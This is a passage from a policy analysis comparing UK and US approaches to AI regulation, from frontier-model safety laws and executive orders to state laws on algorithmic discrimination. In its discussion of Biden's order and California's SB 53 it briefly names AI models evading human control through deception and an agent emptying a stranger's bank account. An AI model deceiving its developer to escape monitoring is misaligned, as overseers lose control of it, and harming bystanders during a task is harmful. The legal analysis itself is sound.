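Before winning power in 2024, the Labour Party promised to legislate on frontier models. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the press expected a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and put the AI Safety Institute at arm's length from ministers. Such a bill would have done little for benefit claimants. A speaker in a UK Parliament committee session complained that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

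The government has not introduced the bill. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. Developers who copy material without a licence risk a civil claim from its owners, which is different from a ban on training.

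Ministers now want an international agreement first and hope to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to get one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his argument that no single country could legislate for models that companies develop first in the United States and then in China. He said a British law would be "counterproductive" if it made the country lose access to those models.

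A country that imports its AI models has a reasonable concern about access to them. Yet *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that the same government had proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A discretionary power is less of a burden than a test that every model must pass, but it could also drive companies away. Data protection law already applies to some companies abroad. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that it applied to Clearview AI, an American company that had collected pictures of faces from the internet.

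Two parliamentary committees want much more. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the human rights committee's 20 recommendations, which include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) also calls for a single AI regulator. Before the committee reported, the government had told it that fixed rules might not suit a fast-moving technology, and had cited the AI Security Institute as evidence that the state was building the capability to earn public trust (UK Parliament published the exchange). This is a weak answer to a human rights committee, given what the institute no longer examines.

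The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) starts from security but also addresses rights. It identifies ten gaps in British AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release. It notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Its recommendations include a duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies. The MPs evidently saw no conflict between these proposals, though neither is close to becoming law. The Council of Europe convention, which Britain has signed but not ratified, adds no binding duty in the meantime.

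### The International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026

The Bletchley summit also led to a regular scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The AI Security Institute provides part of the review's secretariat, but independent experts under Yoshua Bengio control the content. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, covered a wide range of harms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second, is narrower. Both sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic risks" here means broad effects on society, not the AI Act's category of the same name.

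| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Section under malfunctions | No section |
| Privacy | Section under systemic risks | No section |
| Fake content that harms individuals | Own section under malicious use | Part of a section on AI-generated content and crime |
| Human autonomy | No section | New section under systemic risks |
| Labour market | Section under systemic risks | Kept |
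| Environment, copyright, market concentration, global research divide | Sections under systemic risks | No sections |
| Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Sections under malicious use and malfunctions | Kept |

Bias and privacy were therefore dropped, while every subject that a security agency would put first was kept. The section on crime still covers sexual images made without consent.

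Bengio and colleagues explain that, after wide consultation, they chose to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They thought a rigorous review would be most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and wanted to complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel. They acknowledge that the 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and do not argue that these harms have become less serious.

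The first part of the explanation only partly accounts for the selection. Risks to labour markets and human autonomy are not catastrophic in the usual sense, so by including them the new edition goes beyond the institute's remit. If a frontier model's effect on employment counts as an emerging risk, its effect on who gets hired should arguably count too.

The second part has held up better. Although the British claimant had nowhere else to take a claim, the UN panel covered both privacy and discrimination in its preliminary report, five months after the narrower edition appeared.

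The change still matters in Westminster. When Kyle renamed the institute, he cited the 2025 edition's warning that models themselves might become dangerous, but did not mention that edition's section on bias. The speaker who criticised the planned bill also cited the 2025 edition, pointing out that the government had announced no plans to address the broad range of current risks in its "own" safety report. A critic making the same argument from the 2026 edition would have no section on bias or privacy to cite.

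## US federal policy from rights and safety to national security

For fifteen months, the US government classified some AI by its most dangerous capabilities and other AI by its effects on rights and safety. Both classifications came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it without one. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

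### Dangerous models and federal uses

For private developers, Biden's order created the category of "dual-use foundation model". Such a model was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and suited many kinds of task. It also performed well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threatened national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

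- The model makes it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- It enables powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- It evades human control through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. The reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could still be dangerous.

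Developers above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which specialists try to make a model do harm. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence. Developers did not need permission to train or release anything. The department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised the rule when Trump cancelled the order.

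For the government's own AI, Biden's order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to write binding rules. OMB issued them on 28 March 2024 as memo M-24-10, with two categories that could overlap:

- AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services.
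- AI was "safety-impacting" if its output led to an action or decision that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

If a federal agency had used the fraud tool from the HUDERIA example, the tool would have been rights-impacting. Software that controlled a dam would have been safety-impacting, and a program that chose which veterans saw a doctor first would probably have been both. The safety category explicitly included biological and chemical harms, but it was not a category of catastrophic risk, because it set no minimum number of deaths and a serious injury to one worker could be enough for a system to qualify.

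Both categories required an impact assessment, a test in realistic conditions, an independent evaluation, continued monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. For rights-impacting AI, an agency also had to look for discrimination and correct it, consult affected communities, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and give them a human review. Where practicable, it had to let people choose a human instead of the AI. An agency had to stop using any system that did not comply by 1 December 2024 unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

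The two classifications complemented each other but left a large gap between them. A supermarket's CV-screening tool was neither a dual-use foundation model nor a federal system, so a job applicant had to rely on general civil rights law. Findings made under one classification did not have to inform decisions under the other, so a developer could report a dangerous capability to the Commerce Department without a benefits agency learning of it.

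### The rights safeguards that survived

Trump signed an order in January 2025 that told OMB to revise its memo. The replacement, M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, has a single category of "high-impact" AI, which combines most of the old definitions. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services, or on health, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The new definition no longer includes harm to the environment.

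The fraud tool would still qualify, since it would stop people's payments. The main changes are in the duties that follow:

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes, including effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Human review and a chance to appeal | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | Yes, where appropriate |
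| Consultation | Affected communities and the public | Users and the public, where appropriate |
| Specific duty to find and correct discrimination | Yes | No |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Yes | No |
| Option to choose a human instead | Yes, where practicable | No |

Despite the change of president, US federal agencies still have to consider civil rights before they use AI in important decisions, and people can still appeal. The AI Act currently requires less of a European council that buys a CV tool, because the EU has postponed its own assessments until December 2027.

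The missing safeguards would matter in the hypothetical pilot, where the tool wrongly flagged people born abroad far more often than others. M-24-10 required agencies to look for such differences. Under M-25-21, a careful agency would probably still find the gap when assessing effects on civil rights, but a less careful one might never compare the groups. A claimant might also not use her right of appeal because nobody told her that software had flagged her.

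Both memos depend on the phrase "principal basis", which raises the same difficulty as "substantially informed" in the Council of Europe convention. Both also exclude national security systems and let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

The replacement also left a gap between the old safeguards and the new ones. OMB withdrew the old safeguards only four months after they became compulsory, and agencies then had a year, until April 2026, to put the new ones in place. Existing law on privacy, discrimination and fair procedure still applied during that time. But Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing bans on disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. This is the kind of discrimination most likely to result from using postcodes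 in a fraud model.

OMB had the same legal power over agencies in 2025 as in 2024, so its mandate can explain why both memos deal with federal uses of AI, but not why only one contained a specific duty on discrimination.

### The Action Plan and the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and companies often use it. It describes how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage AI risks, including harm to people's civil liberties, safety and economic opportunities. It lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

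Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Part of the governance section would have to change, because it tells organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the people who manage AI risks. The instruction did not mention civil rights, privacy or fairness, so NIST could follow it and still advise an employer to check a CV tool for bias against women, but a cautious official might remove that advice as well.

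The administration does worry about another kind of bias, the political slant of a model's answers. In the same month, Trump signed an order that stops the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A model could satisfy the order by answering questions about history neutrally and still give lower scores to job applicants with foreign names.

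### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, at the time of the Bletchley summit. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI remained in NIST and became industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST (2025).

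The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though the centre's web page gives no date or reason for the change. In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the White House regards the new term as a better description of the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The centre was using its new name by 24 November, when it asked for comments on draft guidance.

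The order did not change what the law covers. It defines "super intelligence" by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) sets out both texts. The official term therefore covers even a simple program that scores benefit claims, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

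NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and studies of foreign systems, including a search for hidden backdoors. The centre also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

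NIST doesn't define "demonstrable", but its examples make more sense if the word means that testers can demonstrate a dangerous capability in a laboratory. If it meant that a harm had already happened, discrimination would be near the top of the list, since an agency can measure it from past decisions, while no one has yet used a model to cause an epidemic. Under the laboratory reading, the centre could also test for loss of control, because an evaluator can observe a model deceiving its operators. NIST's list omits this danger, which Biden's order named, although the words "such as" leave room for it.

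As in Britain, the renaming changed the published priorities more than the daily work. The AI Safety Institute's joint tests with its British counterpart in late 2024 already concentrated on biology, hacking and software development. Its successor has continued in that direction. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments for national security risks, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The draft guidance from November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a model.

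The centre's one possible link to ordinary government services is an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. According to a NIST notice, the centre will support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A benefits agency might therefore learn from the centre's tests before choosing a model. But the tests would cover errors in benefit decisions only if the centre chose to include them, and nothing in the list of demonstrable risks suggests that it will.

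Even within national security, the centre has had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a report from July 2026, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million for the year, roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing assessments of models. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department in August to ask for the reasons and why Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had gone. The ban was temporary or partial, because the centre's page now lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

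### Executive Order 14409 and Claude Mythos

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the most important current order on frontier models, on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of a system for examining new models. NIST's only role is as one of several bodies they must consult.

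The system has four steps, all of them voluntary for the developer:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model, which may still be in development, is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's advanced cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
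4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses first.

The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait considerably longer. The order gave agencies until 1 August to create the benchmark and the voluntary framework, but it sets no threshold itself. It also states that the relevant section does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

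The "covered frontier model" category is much narrower than Biden's "dual-use foundation model". Biden's category could include a model because of biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, and the developer had to report to the government. The new category includes models only for their cyber capabilities. The order would not cover a model that could explain how to make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary agreements. The order does not mention privacy, discrimination or civil rights.

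Testing for capability has an advantage over Biden's temporary threshold of 10^26 operations because training methods improve, so a model below that threshold can be more dangerous than an older one above it. But developers could count the operations themselves, whereas they cannot compare a model with a secret threshold unless officials share the assessment. The public also cannot tell whether the government has set the threshold so high that hardly any model reaches it.

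The order names no model, but the political pressure for it came largely from Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that did so well in the British institute's hacking tests. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to strengthen American defences after models like Mythos revealed serious vulnerabilities. The contents support this account, since much of the order deals with protecting government networks, and it creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

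Mythos prompted the debate, but its abilities did not determine the response. Officials had considered mandatory reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Some had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a model. Trump was due to sign on 21 May but postponed the event, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he signed twelve days later gave the government 30 days and did not require reviews.

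The framework could displease both people who wanted more control over frontier models and people who wanted less. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, interprets the delay and softer language as signs of how much influence technology executives have in the White House. The Congressional Research Service notes that the framework would have gaps if major developers refused to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days were too short to find the dangers. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) think the framework could become the basis for stricter oversight. They also warn that it may be less voluntary than it looks, because companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts.

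The government soon used compulsion anyway. By July, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and Anthropic had to suspend access to the models. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model a few days before it went offline, but the decision resulted more from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders than from CAISI's findings.

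The United States therefore does not rely on capability tests alone to decide which models are too dangerous. The order sets out a technical procedure but gives the government no power to stop a release. The government can do that under export law, which does not require the procedure. A developer cannot tell in advance from either one whether a model will be allowed.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

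On 5 June 2026, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which deals with the government's own use of frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defence and intelligence agencies must work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. They must also ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate lawfully. Defence, energy and intelligence officials must help companies protect their data centres and advanced AI technology, for instance through joint testing and sharing threat intelligence.

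The order and the memorandum complement each other because the same skill is useful for attack and defence. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it, help a criminal exploit it, or help an American agency enter a foreign network. Officials who test such a model before release would learn about both a danger and a tool they might want to use.

This matters for rights because M-25-21 excludes national security systems. An analyst who used a frontier model to select people for surveillance would not have to carry out that memo's impact assessment or offer an appeal. Biden's separate framework for such uses, issued in October 2024, prohibited agencies from tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Trump's memorandum includes a duty to follow the law, which in principle covers the same rights. But a general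 duty is less helpful to an official who needs to know whether a particular use is forbidden, and the person under surveillance will rarely know enough to complain.

### The bills before Congress

Orders and memos may not outlast the president who signed them, and no statute sets out the testing centre's duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's current role into law and authorise $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act, a larger proposal from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

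Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three stronger proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

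Two older bills are useful for comparison. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make AI evaluations by the Energy Department compulsory. Later that year, Democrats reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which addresses discrimination by algorithms. None of the five bills has become law.

| Proposal | Harms it targets | Main measures |
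|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Dangers from frontier models | Federal evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Dangers from frontier models | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Dangers from frontier models, including rapid growth in capabilities and unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
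| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, and erosion of civil liberties and labour markets | Compulsory evaluation of advanced systems |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, health care and public services | Independent evaluations before and after use, and a right for individuals to sue |

The AI Civil Rights Act would help the applicant whom both of Biden's classifications missed. It would apply to private companies as well as public bodies, and would cover a small, old-fashioned scoring program if it affected an important decision. The three December proposals concern frontier AI, so under them a company could keep selling that program however biased it was.

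A developer could comply with all of these measures at once. The AI Civil Rights Act and the frontier proposals all rely on evaluating AI before people are exposed to it, but the evaluators would need different evidence. They would test for discrimination by examining the outcomes of real or simulated decisions about different groups, and for cyber attack capability by having the model try to break into a target system.

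The SAFE AI Act's liability provision might also cover harms that are not catastrophic. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) emptied a stranger's bank account while trying to pay its user's bills, the developer could be liable even though the loss was far too small to threaten national security. The stranger would have a remedy that most catastrophe-centred schemes do not provide. It would not be available immediately, because most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

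Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to putting both framings in one evaluation. Its list of harms includes a significant erosion of civil liberties alongside loss of control and attacks on infrastructure. Evaluators already have cyber ranges for testing attacks, but they would have to develop tests for civil liberties almost from scratch. This is because the same model might help one police force transcribe interviews and another compile files on protesters, and evaluators could not tell which use was more likely by testing the model alone.

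## US state laws on catastrophic risk and on discrimination

Several US states have passed AI laws while Congress is still debating bills. The laws in California and New York address disasters that the most capable models might help cause. Colorado passed a law against discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but replaced it before it took effect.

### Whom California's SB 53 covers

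California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first law on frontier AI safety. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, which SB 53 follows. A committee analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", since it relies on transparency to make developers behave safely.

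AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure used in Biden's cancelled order. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work into stages. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

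Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a short report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The law sets fines only for large frontier developers, so the start-up would not be fined under it for ignoring its duties.

California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

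### What counts as a catastrophe

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
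- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyber attack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, from lawful activities of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property. The definition gives no minimum probability, so developers must decide when a remote danger becomes "material".

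Suppose a large developer could foresee each of the following events, all of them invented:

| Event | Listed kind of incident? | Enough harm in one incident? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a group expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal supervises a model throughout a cyber attack that does $2 billion in damage | No | Yes | No |
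| A chatbot encourages 80 users to kill themselves, in separate conversations | No | No | No |
| A model reveals the medical histories of 30 million people | No | No | No |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 2 million applicants | No | No | No |

The definition of catastrophic risk counts only deaths, serious injuries and property losses, and only when they result from a listed kind of incident. Discrimination, loss of privacy and humiliation therefore fall outside it however many people suffer them. The hiring tool would not meet the definition even if it rejected 200 million people. Deaths can also fall outside it when they happen one at a time, as the chatbot deaths did.

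The omission of cyber attacks in which a person supervises the model is stranger, because security agencies worry about exactly this kind of attack. The legislators presumably wanted to separate what a model does by itself from what a criminal does with a tool. But an attack that disabled a hospital's computer systems would do the same harm whether or not someone was supervising the model.

### What developers must publish and report

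A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own risk thresholds, as the company with the CV tool does under Article 9 of the AI Act. The law sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. The developer may change its thresholds if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law constrains developers mainly by requiring them to follow their published frameworks and banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company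 with at least $500 million in revenue.

California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. About every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The Council of Europe convention mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available, so California's law applies to a dangerous model earlier than the treaty would.

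Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A single injury, rather than 50 casualties, is enough if it results from a loss of control or from the theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also be reportable before anyone is hurt, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that has injured nobody does not count as an incident under the reporting rules, even though the thief may now have a dangerous model.

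The public will see little of these reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing such risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An engineer who found that the company's model scored women lower for the same CV would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act leaves that law and all other legal duties intact, so it does not weaken existing protections against discrimination.

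### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which dealt with "critical harm". TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a compromise adopted much of the California text but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

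The amended definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's, including the three kinds of incident and the exclusions. All six events in the table above would therefore have the same result in New York. An attack that killed 70 people would meet the new threshold but not the original one. New York apparently changed the threshold to match California's, not because of new evidence about how many deaths make a catastrophe.

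The two laws differ mainly in their administration:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules |
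| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement and renew it at least every two years |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

The new office may turn out to be the most important difference. Developers will fund it through fees, and it can require them to publish or report more than the act lists. But its rules must serve the act's purpose of safety and transparency for frontier models, so it would have no obvious reason to ask about hiring or benefits. The act also gives individuals no right to sue over a violation.

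### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, classified AI systems by the decisions they were used in rather than by the model. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which made consequential decisions or were a "substantial factor" in them. Alston & Bird list education, employment, financial services, healthcare, housing and insurance among the areas covered. The law set no minimum for computing power, so an old and simple scoring program could qualify.

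The law addressed "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The term included unintended discrimination, and a single rejected applicant could be a victim.

Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments, and the law required reports to the state's attorney general. A person who received an adverse decision could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal.

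The CV tool from the EU example would have been high-risk in Colorado too. A supermarket chain that used it would have had to assess its impact, which the EU's AI Act does not require. Small businesses were exempt from some of the duties.

None of this took effect. The law was due to start in February 2026, and legislators tried to rewrite it in a 2025 special session. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that criticism stalled each bill until Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, proposed a delay to 30 June 2026. Polis then brought together companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. After a company challenged the law in federal court, the attorney general said he would not enforce it while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

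Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law ends the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Byte Back (2026), it covers only technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the American privacy group EPIC criticises the removal of requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people about AI's role in consequential decisions. After an adverse decision, people can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision.

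Colorado has moved from preventing discrimination to relying on individual complaints. Suppose a CV-screening tool shortlists men more often than equally qualified women. The 2024 law required employers to look for that kind of gap. Under the 2026 law, a rejected woman may confirm that her data are correct and receive a human review, but never learn that the tool rejects women more often. Discrimination remains illegal under general civil rights law, but she would need evidence, which the 2024 law's impact assessment might have provided.

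### Illinois and Texas

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for those groups, and they must notify workers when they use AI for these decisions. The law does not require an impact assessment, but an employer cannot defend a discriminatory tool by showing that the discrimination was unintended.

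Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which Mondaq's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw* discusses, takes nearly the opposite approach. It forbids developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove that intent. A company that unknowingly trained a CV tool on biased hiring records would probably break the Illinois rule but comply with the Texas one.

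### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state laws with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The text in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names only one state law, Colorado's. According to DLA Piper (2025), a leaked draft also criticised SB 53, but the final order does not.

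The order argues against the two kinds of law separately. It claims that state laws like Colorado's may force models to "produce false results" to give groups equal outcomes. It therefore directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

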